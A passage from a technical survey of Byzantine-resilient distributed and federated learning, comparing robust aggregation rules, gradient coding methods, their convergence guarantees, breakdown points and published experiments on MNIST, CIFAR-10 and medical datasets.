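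*Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023) also recovers the exact result, but needs only f + 1 copies because the server does some of the computation. With f + 1 copies, at least one honest client processes each part. If the copies disagree, the server asks the clients for further details and computes at most f disputed gradients itself to find out which clients sent false values. With six clients and f = 1, each client would process two parts instead of three. The lower bound of 2f + 1 copies still holds when the server only decodes what it receives. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (2024) uses a few extra copies to reduce the server's computation. With f + u copies, the number of gradients the server computes falls in proportion to 1/u.

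*Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) uses redundancy to improve an ordinary robust aggregation rule. The devices receive overlapping data before training and send coded gradients, which differ less from one another than gradients from separate datasets. This makes Byzantine vectors stand out more, but unlike in DRACO, the aggregate is not exact.

*Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (2026) also gives up locating the attackers. Its decoder favours smooth solutions, which limits how far a few false results can distort the answer. The worst-case error is of order $(f/n)^{6/5}$, so it approaches zero as the network grows only if f grows more slowly than n. Ignoring constants, ten attackers among 100 machines give an error of about 0.06, and 100 among 10,000 give about 0.004.

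## What convexity changes in the guarantees

DRACO gives the server the exact gradient, so ordinary convergence proofs apply to it unchanged. The other seven methods have proofs of their own, which differ in the losses they cover, the data they assume and the quantity they bound:

| Method | Loss in the original proof | Quantity bounded | Data | Error floor | Later proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
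| GeoMed | Strongly convex | Distance to minimiser | I.i.d. | $\sqrt{df/N}$ | Smooth non-convex |
| Byzantine SGD | Convex, strongly convex | Gap in loss | I.i.d., fresh examples | None | Non-convex, for a changed algorithm (SafeguardSGD) |
| RSA | Strongly convex | Squared distance to minimiser | Heterogeneous | $f^2d$ × squared penalty strength | Weakly convex |
| Krum | Convex or not | Size of gradient | I.i.d. | $c\sqrt d\,\sigma$ | Smooth, heterogeneous data, for a changed version |
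| Bulyan | As for Krum | Size of gradient | I.i.d. | $c\sqrt d\,\sigma$ | – |
| Median | Strongly convex, convex, non-convex | Distance, gap or gradient | I.i.d. | $\frac{f}{n\sqrt b}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac1b$ | Heterogeneous data |
| Trimmed mean | Strongly convex, convex, non-convex | Distance, gap or gradient | I.i.d. | $\frac{f}{n\sqrt b}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$ | Heterogeneous data |
| DRACO | Any that ordinary training handles | As in ordinary training | Shared between clients | None from attackers | Not needed |

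The floors leave out constants and logarithms, and those for the median and trimmed mean also treat d as fixed. N is the total number of examples, b is the number per client, σ is the noise per parameter, and c is the multiple from Krum's proof.

The methods also make different assumptions about gradient noise. GeoMed and trimmed mean assume that extreme gradients are rare, while Krum and Bulyan assume that the noise vanishes along with the gradient. Byzantine SGD needs a hard limit on the noise, which even normally distributed noise violates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* argues that real training often violates these assumptions, and that their variety makes the methods hard to compare.

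### A bounded error is enough for a smooth loss

Let $R_t$ be the server's aggregate in round t and $e_t=R_t-\nabla F(w_t)$ its error. If the loss is L-smooth, the step $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta R_t$ satisfies

$$F(w_{t+1})\le F(w_t)-\eta\langle\nabla F(w_t),R_t\rangle+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\|R_t\|^2$$

For any two vectors, $2\langle a,b\rangle=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-\|a-b\|^2$. Applying this to the inner product gives

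$$F(w_{t+1})\le F(w_t)-\frac\eta2\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2+\frac\eta2\|e_t\|^2-\frac\eta2(1-L\eta)\|R_t\|^2$$

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) use this inequality as a lemma in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. If the learning rate η is at most 1/L, the last term is never positive, so we can drop it. One step then lowers the loss by at least $\frac\eta2\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2-\frac\eta2\|e_t\|^2$, so training makes progress whenever the gradient has a larger norm than the error.

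In the seven-client example, the geometric median is 0.05 away from the honest mean, whose squared length is about 5.2. If the honest mean is the true gradient, a step using the geometric median lowers the loss by at least 2.6η. The ordinary mean has a squared error of about 47, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that a step using it lowers the loss.

Adding up T rounds cancels all the intermediate losses and leaves

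$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2\le\frac{2\,(F(w_0)-\min F)}{\eta T}+\max_t\|e_t\|^2$$

Suppose a classifier starts by giving ten classes equal probability, so its loss is log 10, or about 2.3. With η = 0.1, 10,000 rounds and an error of at most 0.1 in every round, the average squared gradient norm is at most 0.0046 + 0.01 = 0.0146, so at least one of the models produced during training has a gradient norm of at most 0.121. Running more rounds reduces the 0.0046 but not the 0.01, which comes from the error in each round.

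This argument doesn't require convexity. For smooth non-convex losses, any rule that keeps its error below some E in every round is guaranteed to reduce the size of the gradient to a floor of E. That guarantee is for the average over all rounds, so the last model may be worse.

### What strong convexity adds

For a strongly convex loss, minimising both sides of the definition over $w'$ gives

$$\|\nabla F(w)\|^2\ge2\mu\,(F(w)-F(w^*))$$

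The gradient can therefore be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Inserting this into the inequality for one step gives

$$F(w_{t+1})-F(w^*)\le(1-\eta\mu)\,(F(w_t)-F(w^*))+\frac\eta2E^2$$

Each round now shrinks the errors of earlier rounds, and after T rounds

$$F(w_T)-F(w^*)\le(1-\eta\mu)^T(F(w_0)-F(w^*))+\frac{E^2}{2\mu}$$

The gap in loss is at least $\frac\mu2\|w_T-w^*\|^2$, so the final model ends up within about E/μ of the minimiser. In the non-convex case, the same bound E guaranteed only a small gradient at some iteration. The starting error also shrinks exponentially in T instead of as 1/T.

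How useful this guarantee is depends on μ. With E = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, a typical regularisation strength, the final model is only guaranteed to be within a distance of 10 from the minimiser, and the starting point may already be that close.

For a loss $F$ that is convex but not strongly convex, the gap between the loss at $w$ and the minimum loss is at most $\|\nabla F(w)\|\,\|w-w^*\|$, where $w^*$ is a minimiser. If the gradient has length $E$ and the model is within a distance $D$ of a minimiser, the gap is at most $ED$.

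The proof also works without strong convexity, because it uses only the inequality between gradient and loss. The loss $w^2+3\sin^2w$ is not convex, but it satisfies such an inequality, and its only stationary point is the minimum at 0. The losses of deep networks do not satisfy it everywhere, since they have saddle points.

### The geometric median without convexity

If all honest gradients lie within r of the true gradient and a quarter of the clients are Byzantine, Chen and colleagues' lemma limits the geometric median's error to 3r. On any smooth loss, the average squared gradient norm therefore falls to about 9r² or less. On a μ-strongly convex loss, the model comes within about 3r/μ of the minimiser.

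The "convex" label that Dong and colleagues give GeoMed applies to the 2017 proof, which tracked the distance to the minimiser. The same lemma could have covered non-convex losses if the proof had tracked the loss instead.

Zuo and colleagues give a full proof for a federated version, RAGA. Each client takes several local steps and sends the average of the gradients it computed. The server then approximates the geometric median of these averages, giving more weight to clients with more data. For non-convex losses with bounded gradients, RAGA converges at a rate of $1/T^{2/3-\delta}$ for any δ between 0 and 2/3. For strongly convex losses, it converges exponentially. Both results require the Byzantine clients to hold less than half of all the data. They allow heterogeneous data, but an error floor then remains.

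The descent argument gives a much weaker guarantee for Byzantine SGD. The algorithm's check on the current gradient allows errors of up to 7V, where V is the limit on honest noise, so attackers can shift the average by up to 7Vf/n in a single round. With a convex loss, the server's records make the long-run harm vanish. Without convexity, the argument rests only on the per-round limit, and the collapse of ResNet-20 suggests that this limit is too loose. The argument doesn't apply to RSA, because the server adds up signs and never estimates a gradient.

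### One coefficient for each rule

Two general frameworks analyze the aggregation rule separately from the loss. Each measures a rule by a single number and has one convergence theorem that covers every rule with such a number.

In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, this number is the resilience coefficient λ (unrelated to the penalty in RSA). For any n vectors and any choice of n − f of them as the honest set, the aggregate must lie within λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors from the honest mean. Allouah and colleagues use κ, which works like Bareilles and colleagues' κ* for Krum and limits the squared error relative to the average *squared* distance of the honest vectors from their mean. For 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and a model with at least 360 parameters, the proven values are:

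| Rule | λ | κ | Formula for κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 0.84 | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ |
| Geometric median | 2.0 | 5.1 | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 10.5 | 5.1 | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ |
| Krum (changed version) | 2.1 | 6.8 | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.11 | 0.125 | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ |

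The two columns use different units, so values can only be compared within a column. The median looks much worse than the geometric median under λ because the older proof gives an error bound that grows with the number of parameters or clients. The two medians are the same for single numbers, and Allouah and colleagues noticed that a bound for single numbers carries over to vectors one coordinate at a time, which removes the growth.

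Neither table includes Bulyan. Byzantine SGD and RSA do not fit the definitions, since their steps depend on more than the vectors of one round.

The lower limit on κ follows from a short example. Suppose 90 clients send 0 and 10 send 1. If the 10 that sent 1 are Byzantine, every honest client sent 0, so the rule must return 0. But the Byzantine clients could instead be 10 of those that sent 0. The honest mean is then 1/9, so returning 0 gives an unavoidable error of 1/9.

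With heterogeneous data and full gradients, κG² bounds the squared error in every round, where G is the heterogeneity bound. Allouah and colleagues prove that, with η = 1/L, the model the server returns satisfies

$$\|\nabla F_H(\hat w)\|^2\le4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,(F_H(w_0)-\min F_H)}{T}$$

This uses the same descent argument, with larger constants because the server has to pick one model without access to the true gradients. No algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient norm below the order of (f/n)G², where G measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. This lower bound is zero when all honest clients have the same gradient.

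The trimmed mean also has an advantage when attackers are rare, because its κ goes to zero with f/n, while κ for the median, the geometric median and Krum stays at 4 or more. Suppose 50 honest clients send −1, 50 send 1, and one Byzantine client sends 1. The honest mean is 0, but those three methods all return 1. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and returns about 0.01.

To repair the other rules, Allouah and colleagues add a step called *nearest neighbour mixing*. Before aggregating, the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the vector itself. They prove that this changes κ to at most

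$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

The extra step lowers the bound for the geometric median from 4.1 to 0.41 when one of 100 clients is Byzantine, but raises it from 5.1 to 5.4 when ten are. It therefore improves the bound only when a small minority of clients is Byzantine.

In practice it helped far more than that. Allouah and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. They used client momentum throughout. These are the accuracies under the most damaging of five attacks, taking the best point of each training run:

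| Rule | Alone | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

Training without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy. With four attackers among 17, mixing raises the bound on κ for the geometric median from 8.3 to 23, yet it also raised that rule's accuracy by 17 points. The trimmed mean has the best coefficient, but without mixing it was much less accurate than the geometric median. The coefficients describe the worst possible set of vectors, which these attacks evidently did not produce, so they are a poor guide to which rule will do best in a given test.

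### Noise can defeat a rule that ignores the past

With noisy mini-batch gradients, the error may never shrink, even on a strongly convex loss. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for every method whose result does not depend on which client sent which gradient within each round. These methods include Krum, Bulyan, both medians and the trimmed mean when clients send plain gradients.

Their proof uses two problems that look identical to the server. Here is a version with 1,000 clients, of which up to 60 may be Byzantine:

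- In the first problem, every client is honest and the loss is $\frac12w^2-0.1w$, with its minimum at 0.1. Each client sends $w$ with probability 99% and $w-10$ with probability 1%, which is right on average.
- In the second problem, the loss is $\frac12w^2$, with its minimum at 0. Honest clients always send $w$. Byzantine clients send $w-10$ just as often as it would have appeared in the first problem.

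In both problems, about ten of the 1,000 vectors in each round are $w-10$ and the rest are $w$. A server that doesn't use information about which client sent each vector cannot distinguish the two problems, so its answer is at least 0.05 away from one of the two minimisers, however long it trains. The median settles at 0 in both problems, but 0 is not the minimiser in the first, where no client is attacking.

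In general, the expected gap in loss is at least of order $(f/n)\sigma^2/\mu$, where σ² is now the variance of a whole mini-batch gradient. If the curvature in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, the minimisers would be 10 apart instead of 0.1. Larger mini-batches reduce σ² and therefore the error. The result is an error floor and does not contradict the descent argument, although Karimireddy and colleagues call it a failure to converge.

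A server can tell the two problems apart if it records what each client sends. After 1,000 rounds of the first problem, every client has sent $w-10$ about ten times. In the second, 940 clients have never sent it, and the other 60 have sent it about 167 times each. Byzantine SGD keeps such records, so the result does not apply to it. This exemption requires the same clients to stay Byzantine throughout, because the error floor applies to every algorithm if attackers can take over different clients in every round.

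Some rules also have trouble with ordinary data. Karimireddy and colleagues made each MNIST digit class half as common as the one before, then spread the data evenly over 16 honest clients. With one image per mini-batch, most gradients came from the two most common classes. Under Krum and both medians, the model learned only those two classes and stopped at 75% accuracy. Under the trimmed mean, it did not stall there.

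### How client momentum repairs this

Client momentum gives a memoryless rule some memory without any records at the server. Each honest client sends

$$m_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,g_i+\beta\,m_i$$

where β is a number just below 1. The message averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. Once the average has settled, its variance is (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single gradient, or about one 19th for β = 0.9. As with Byzantine SGD's running sums, a constant push from an attacker does not average out, so it has less noise to hide in.

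In the first problem, averaging with β = 0.99 spreads out each client's rare values of $w-10$. Once the model has settled, the median of these averages is about $w-0.09$, so training ends near 0.09, close to the correct 0.1, instead of at 0. In the second problem, the 940 honest clients still send $w$, so training correctly ends at 0.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for smooth non-convex losses and i.i.d. data, momentum and a suitable robust rule bring the average squared gradient down to order

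$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\frac fn\right)}$$

The error bound approaches zero as T grows. The learning rate and 1 − β both shrink as 1/√T, so momentum averages over more past rounds in a longer run. With ten Byzantine clients among 100, the sum in brackets is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 11 times as many rounds as without attackers, ignoring constants.

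*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* pairs momentum with a rule called *centred clipping*. The server starts from the previous aggregate, limits how far each client's momentum can be from it, and averages the results. The guarantee for this rule covers at most 10% Byzantine clients and has a constant of 4,000, which was not optimised. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* extends the result to every rule with a coefficient λ and to any number f of Byzantine clients below n/2, where n is the total number of clients. The honest clients' momentum averages move closer together as training goes on, but they lag behind the true gradient because they contain old gradients, so the proof has to track the loss and this lag together.

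Momentum cannot remove the error floor caused by heterogeneous data, because the clients' true gradients differ even without noise. In Allouah and colleagues' theorem for the noisy case, the other terms vanish as T grows, but a term of 36κG² remains. The momentum results also guarantee only a small gradient, whereas SafeguardSGD's theorem rules out clear saddle points.

*Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) combines momentum with a simpler version of Byzantine SGD's test. The server averages only the client momentums that are within a set distance of at least half of all the momentums. For non-convex losses, the floor on the squared gradient is of order $(f/n)^2\zeta^2$, where ζ is the *largest* distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. The paper proves that no algorithm can do better under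 this measure of heterogeneity.

Whether the new bound improves on (f/n)G² depends on how the clients differ. With 10% Byzantine clients, it does if ζ/G is less than about 3.2. Murata and colleagues measured ratios of roughly 1 to 3 for several neural networks. If 19 honest clients have the same gradient and a twentieth honest client has a different one, the ratio is about 4.4, and the new bound is better only when fewer than about 5% of the clients are Byzantine.

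### The price of a non-convex loss

Shi and colleagues work out how many gradients training needs when the data are heterogeneous. They consider methods that combine past gradients linearly at the clients, as momentum does, and use a rule with coefficient κ at the server. Some error always remains, and the question is how long it takes to get the gradient's length within ε of that floor. One query means that every honest client computes one mini-batch gradient. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their lower bounds are:

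| Loss | Floor | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | $\sqrt\kappa\,G$ | $\frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-f)\varepsilon^2}+\sqrt{\frac L\mu}$ |
| Non-convex | $\sqrt\kappa\,G$ | $L\,(F_H(w_0)-\min F_H)\left(\frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-f)\varepsilon^4}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$ |

By this measure, convexity does not change the error floor, but it makes convergence much faster. For the trimmed mean with ten Byzantine clients among 100, σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and $L(F_H(w_0)-\min F_H)=1$, the formulas give about 8,500 queries for a strongly convex loss, if L/μ is moderate, and 85 million for a non-convex one.

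The exponent 4 comes from a loss built like a chain with about 1/ε² links. Each gradient query can reveal only the next link, and when gradients are noisy, it does so with probability of order ε²/σ². Finding one link therefore takes about σ²/ε² queries, and finding all of them takes about σ²/ε⁴.

The κ term does not shrink when more honest clients join, because attackers can disguise malicious updates as normal differences between individual clients, and averaging over more clients does not reduce those differences.

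Shi and colleagues also construct methods to match these bounds, using acceleration and variance reduction. For non-convex losses, the methods match the bounds up to logarithmic factors, and earlier momentum methods already came close. For strongly convex losses, they match only if L/μ is treated as a constant. The upper bound on the floor is √(L/μ) times the lower bound, or 100 times when L/μ is 10,000.

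Their bounds are for the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular rule may do better. Alistarh and colleagues' lower bound is for the best possible rule, and for i.i.d. data it has $(f/n)^2$ in place of κ, which in the example is 0.01 instead of 0.84. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, RSA's floor grows with the number of Byzantine clients f, while the floor of other methods depends on the fraction f/n.

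### Losses with kinks and other assumptions

The descent argument needs smoothness. For $F(w)=|w|$, a step of 0.1 from $w=0.05$ moves $w$ to −0.05 and leaves the loss unchanged, even though the gradient has length 1 and no error. Many neural networks have kinks like the one at $w=0$ because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Zhu and Ling's analysis of RSA covers some non-smooth losses, because a weakly convex loss can have kinks that point downward, like the one in |w|. It does not cover losses with kinks that point upward, like the one in −|w|, because adding a parabola cannot make them convex. ReLU networks can have both kinds of kink.

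Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning Employing Normalized Gradients on Non-IID Datasets*, propose Fed-NGA, where the server rescales every gradient to length 1 and takes the average. They prove that it converges with no error floor for smooth losses, both non-convex and strongly convex, even with heterogeneous data.

This seems to contradict the lower bounds, but the explanation lies in how they measure heterogeneity. They assume that, at every model, each client's gradient has nearly the same *direction* as the overall gradient. If θ limits the distance between the two unit vectors, an honest client contributes at least 1 − θ²/2 in the right direction, and a Byzantine one at worst −1. With clients of equal size, the total is positive if

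$$\left(2-\frac{\theta^2}{2}\right)\left(1-\frac fn\right)>1$$

For angles of up to 60 degrees, θ is 1 and the method tolerates just under a third of the clients being Byzantine. But gradients that point roughly the same way can add up to zero only if each is zero, so the assumption requires all clients to share the same stationary points. This removes the disagreement that causes the floor. Two clients with losses $\frac12(x-1)^2$ and $\frac12(x+1)^2$ violate the assumption, because their gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between −1 and 1.

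In *Bant*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues have the server test each client's gradient on a small dataset of its own. The server gives a client more weight if its gradient lowers the loss on that data. Their main theorem for this method assumes that the loss on the server's data is convex as well as smooth. To overcome this limitation, they present a second method, AutoBant, which chooses all the weights together so that the next step lowers the server's loss as much as possible.

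## How many hostile clients the methods withstand

A server without trustworthy data of its own can only compare the clients' messages with one another, which fails once half of the clients are Byzantine. In *Bant*, the server has such data, so it can test each client's gradient without relying on the other clients.

### Why the limit is one half

Suppose ten of 20 clients behave as if their loss were $\frac12(w-a)^2$, and the other ten as if theirs were $\frac12(w+a)^2$. The best model is $a$ if the first ten are honest and $-a$ if the other ten are. The server receives the same messages in every round in both cases, so it returns the same model. That model is at least a distance $a$ from one of the two correct answers, and $a$ can be arbitrarily large.

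Stronger assumptions about the loss or the data do not help, because both losses are already strongly convex and smooth. All the honest clients also have the same loss, so the heterogeneity bound G is zero. Keeping records of each client's behavior doesn't help either, because both groups behave consistently. The argument also holds if more than half of the clients are Byzantine, because the surplus ones can send the same messages in both cases. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) cites a 2021 proof of this limit by Liu, Gupta and Vaidya.

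When just under half the clients are Byzantine, a guarantee is possible but weak. The lowest coefficient κ that any rule can have is f/(n − 2f), where f of the n clients are Byzantine. With 100 clients, this minimum is 0.5 if 25 are Byzantine and 24.5 if 49 are.

### The limit for each method

Krum and Bulyan stop short of one half because they need spare honest clients. These are the largest numbers of Byzantine clients that satisfy each method's own condition:

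| Method | Condition | 7 clients | 20 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 2 | 8 | 48 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 3 | 9 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2, with at least f values trimmed at each end | 3 | 9 | 49 |
| GeoMed | More than 2f batches | 3 | 9 | 49 |
| Byzantine SGD | f < n/2 | 3 | 9 | 49 |
| DRACO, cyclic code | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 3 | 9 | 49 |
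| DRACO, repetition code | n is a multiple of 2f + 1 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| RSA | None in the theorem, but f < n/2 for a useful server model | 3 | 9 | 49 |

Bulyan needs many clients to come close to the 25% that Dong and colleagues list. It tolerates 14% hostile clients with seven clients in total, 20% with 20 and 24% with 100. GeoMed reaches the numbers in the table only with one client per batch. With 100 clients in 20 batches of five, it tolerates nine hostile clients. DRACO's repetition code does badly with 20 and 100 clients because the largest odd group sizes that divide these numbers are five and 25.

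If a method judges each round separately, its limit applies to the clients that take part in that round. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server picks ten at random, at least half of those ten are Byzantine in about 2.5% of rounds. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) therefore uses every client in every round.

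### Heterogeneous data lower the limit

If a constant G bounds the differences between honest gradients, heterogeneity raises the error floor but leaves the breakdown point at one half. For many losses, no constant is large enough. In linear regression, for example, the gradients of two clients with different data can move further apart without limit as the model moves away from the minimiser. A more realistic bound lets the differences grow with the gradient:

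$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2$$

The breakdown point can then be well below one half. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) credits this result to another 2023 paper by Allouah and colleagues.

An example with 100 clients shows why. Suppose one parameter matters only to some clients, such as the weight of a word that few people type. For 25 honest clients, the loss is $\frac12(w-10)^2$. The other 50 honest clients never use the word, so their gradient is always zero. The 25 Byzantine clients send gradients as if their loss were $\frac12(w+10)^2$. The correct answer is 10. If the two groups of 25 swapped roles, the correct answer would be −10, but the server would receive the same messages. Any rule gives the same result in both cases, so 25 Byzantine clients out of 100 are enough to make it fail in at least one of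 them.

In this example G is zero and B² is 2, since the average squared difference between honest gradients and their mean is twice the squared length of the mean. The same construction works whenever

$$\frac fn\ge\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

so the breakdown point is at most 33% for B² = 1, 25% for B² = 2 and 10% for B² = 8.

Tests show a similar decline. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, divided MNIST among 20 clients, six of them Byzantine. They dealt out part of the images at random and the rest in order of their labels, so that a larger sorted share made the clients differ more. These are the accuracies of a convolutional network under the most damaging of six attacks:

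| Share of images sorted by label | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| 60% | 52.8% | 33.6% |
| 70% | 9.2% | 10.3% |

Six attackers are well within the nominal limit of nine for both rules, yet at 70% the network did no better than random guessing.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

The server can make the honest messages more alike before it applies a robust rule. In *bucketing*, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2022, the server randomly groups the messages into buckets of size s and passes the average of each bucket to the rule. Averaging divides the variance of the honest messages by about s. However, one Byzantine message corrupts the average of its bucket, so the limit on Byzantine clients falls from n/2 to n/(2s), the same trade-off as with GeoMed's batches.

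When 20 clients are randomly sorted into buckets of two, five attackers spoil five of the ten buckets in about 52% of rounds. In a test by Wang and colleagues with large reversed gradients, rules with bucketing failed with more than four attackers. The same rules without bucketing withstood at least six.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each message with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, still gives the rule n messages and does not lower the limit in this way. It improves the proven coefficient κ only if

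$$\frac fn<\frac{\kappa}{8+9\kappa}$$

The right-hand side is below one ninth no matter how large κ is. But mixing helped at much higher fractions of attackers, as it did in Allouah and colleagues' tests. In the test with large reversed gradients and half of the images sorted by label, rules with mixing kept a high accuracy even with nine attackers among 20 clients, while the same rules without mixing deteriorated with more than six.

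Mixing also failed on very uneven data. With six attackers, it improved most of the rules when the sorted share was at most 60%, but even with mixing they failed above 80%. Messages from honest clients with different digits are then so far apart that an honest message's nearest neighbours often include hostile ones.

### Assuming too few or too many attackers

Trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan take an assumed number of Byzantine clients, $\hat f$, as input, but the server rarely knows the true number, $f$. Setting $\hat f$ too low removes the protection. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two Byzantine clients send −20. A trimmed mean with $\hat f=1$ drops one −20 and the 1.2, and the remaining values average −3.2. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that training can diverge when $\hat f$ is too low, even if a small gradient guarantees that the loss is close to its minimum.

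Setting $\hat f$ too high makes the server ignore honest clients. Suppose ten of 100 clients are Byzantine but the server assumes 40. If 40 honest clients send 1, while 50 honest and ten Byzantine clients send 0, the rule must allow for the possibility that all 40 clients sending 1 are hostile. The others agree exactly, so the rule has to return 0, although the honest mean is 0.44. In general, κ is at least

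$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

With ten Byzantine clients among 100, this lower limit is 0.125 for $\hat f=10$, 0.8 for $\hat f=40$ and 1.2 for $\hat f=49$. Chen, Zhang and Huang show that Krum combined with mixing comes within a constant factor of 84 of the limit. The floor on the squared gradient is proportional to the limit times G², so a cautiously high $\hat f$ raises the floor most when the clients' data are very different.

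They tested this by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and a trimmed mean. Either all clients were honest or four of them sent random noise:

| Assumed $\hat f$ | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, nearly even data | Four attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, nearly even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
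| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

When data was split nearly evenly among clients, underestimating the number of attackers by one lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by less than two. When the split was very uneven, overestimating by three lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

With $\hat f=7$, the trimmed mean keeps only the two middle values of 16, which makes it the coordinate-wise median. The bottom row therefore also shows that, without attackers, the median loses about two points on nearly even data and 22 on very uneven data. The median doesn't need $\hat f$ because it always trims as if the number of hostile clients were the largest possible.

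### Groups of four or six hospitals

In medical federated learning, a few hospitals often train a model together, so one attacker is a large fraction of the group. Malkani, a master's student, carried out 54,214 training runs on three medical datasets with four or six clients each. The models were linear and had convex losses, so non-convexity cannot explain the methods' failures.

With four hospitals and one attacker, there are too few clients for Krum, which needs five, or Bulyan, which needs seven. The trimmed mean again becomes the median. With six hospitals, Krum can handle one attacker but not two, and Bulyan cannot handle any. Bucketing is impossible with four hospitals, and with six it leaves only three buckets.

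If the server gives more weight to hospitals with more data, the attack a method can withstand depends on how much data the hostile hospitals hold, not only on how many there are. In a collection of skin-lesion images, one of the six centres held 53.4% of the training data. The geometric median and the median, when weighted by data, then always return that centre's update, because the other five together have less than half the weight. When that centre attacked, accuracy under the weighted median fell close to random guessing.

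Part of the damage from such an attack comes from losing the attacker's honest data, which no aggregation rule can restore. Malkani separated the two effects by repeating each run with the attacking hospital absent. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the largest centre attacked:

| Rule | Loss of its data | Attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| Median | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median, weighted by data | −11.4 | −25.1 |
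| Geometric median | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Geometric median, weighted by data | −14.6 | −19.5 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted after trimming | −12.1 | −3.0 |

Without weights, the median and geometric median lost more accuracy to the missing data than to the attack. The trimmed mean also limited the attack's effect because it discarded values by count and used the weights only to average the rest.

Krum did poorly even when every centre was honest. Its accuracy on the skin images was 23.2%, against 49.6% for the unweighted mean. It never selected the largest centre's update.

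### Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

Dong and colleagues ran their own test on MNIST with a convex loss and ten clients, two of them Byzantine. Every method in their table can tolerate two attackers among ten clients except Bulyan, which needs 11 clients, so the test provides little evidence about attacks near the methods' limits.

What the attackers send also matters. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) that attackers can do harm without sending conspicuous values. The attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, then all send the mean shifted by a fraction of that standard deviation.

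Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, in *Fall of Empires*, had attackers send the honest mean multiplied by a negative number, so that the aggregate points away from the true gradient. The number can be small. Suppose six honest clients send −1.0, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.4 for one parameter. Their mean is 0.2, and three Byzantine clients send −0.5 times this, or −0.1. The rules then return:

| Rule | Result |
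|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 |
| Median and geometric median | −0.10 |
| Krum | −0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping three at each end | −0.03 |

Only the plain mean keeps the right sign. The robust rules favour values in the middle, where the attackers have placed theirs. This is consistent with the proofs, which limit the error only relative to the honest clients' spread. Here the spread is about four times the mean, so an error within that limit can still reverse the step.

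Both attacks therefore become weaker when honest clients agree more closely. Li, Ngai and Voigt found that the small-shift attack did almost no harm on MNIST. On evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, where gradients vary more, it cut the accuracy of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean to 10% when clients sent single mini-batch gradients. The attack did less damage with larger mini-batches, and far less when clients took 50 local steps per round.

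Average accuracy can hide harm to individual clients. In Malkani's tests on heart-disease data, a shift of one standard deviation was the mildest attack on average. Yet the honest hospital with the lowest accuracy lost 9.5 percentage points under the median, compared with only 0.3 under the plain mean.

### The 2023 comparison

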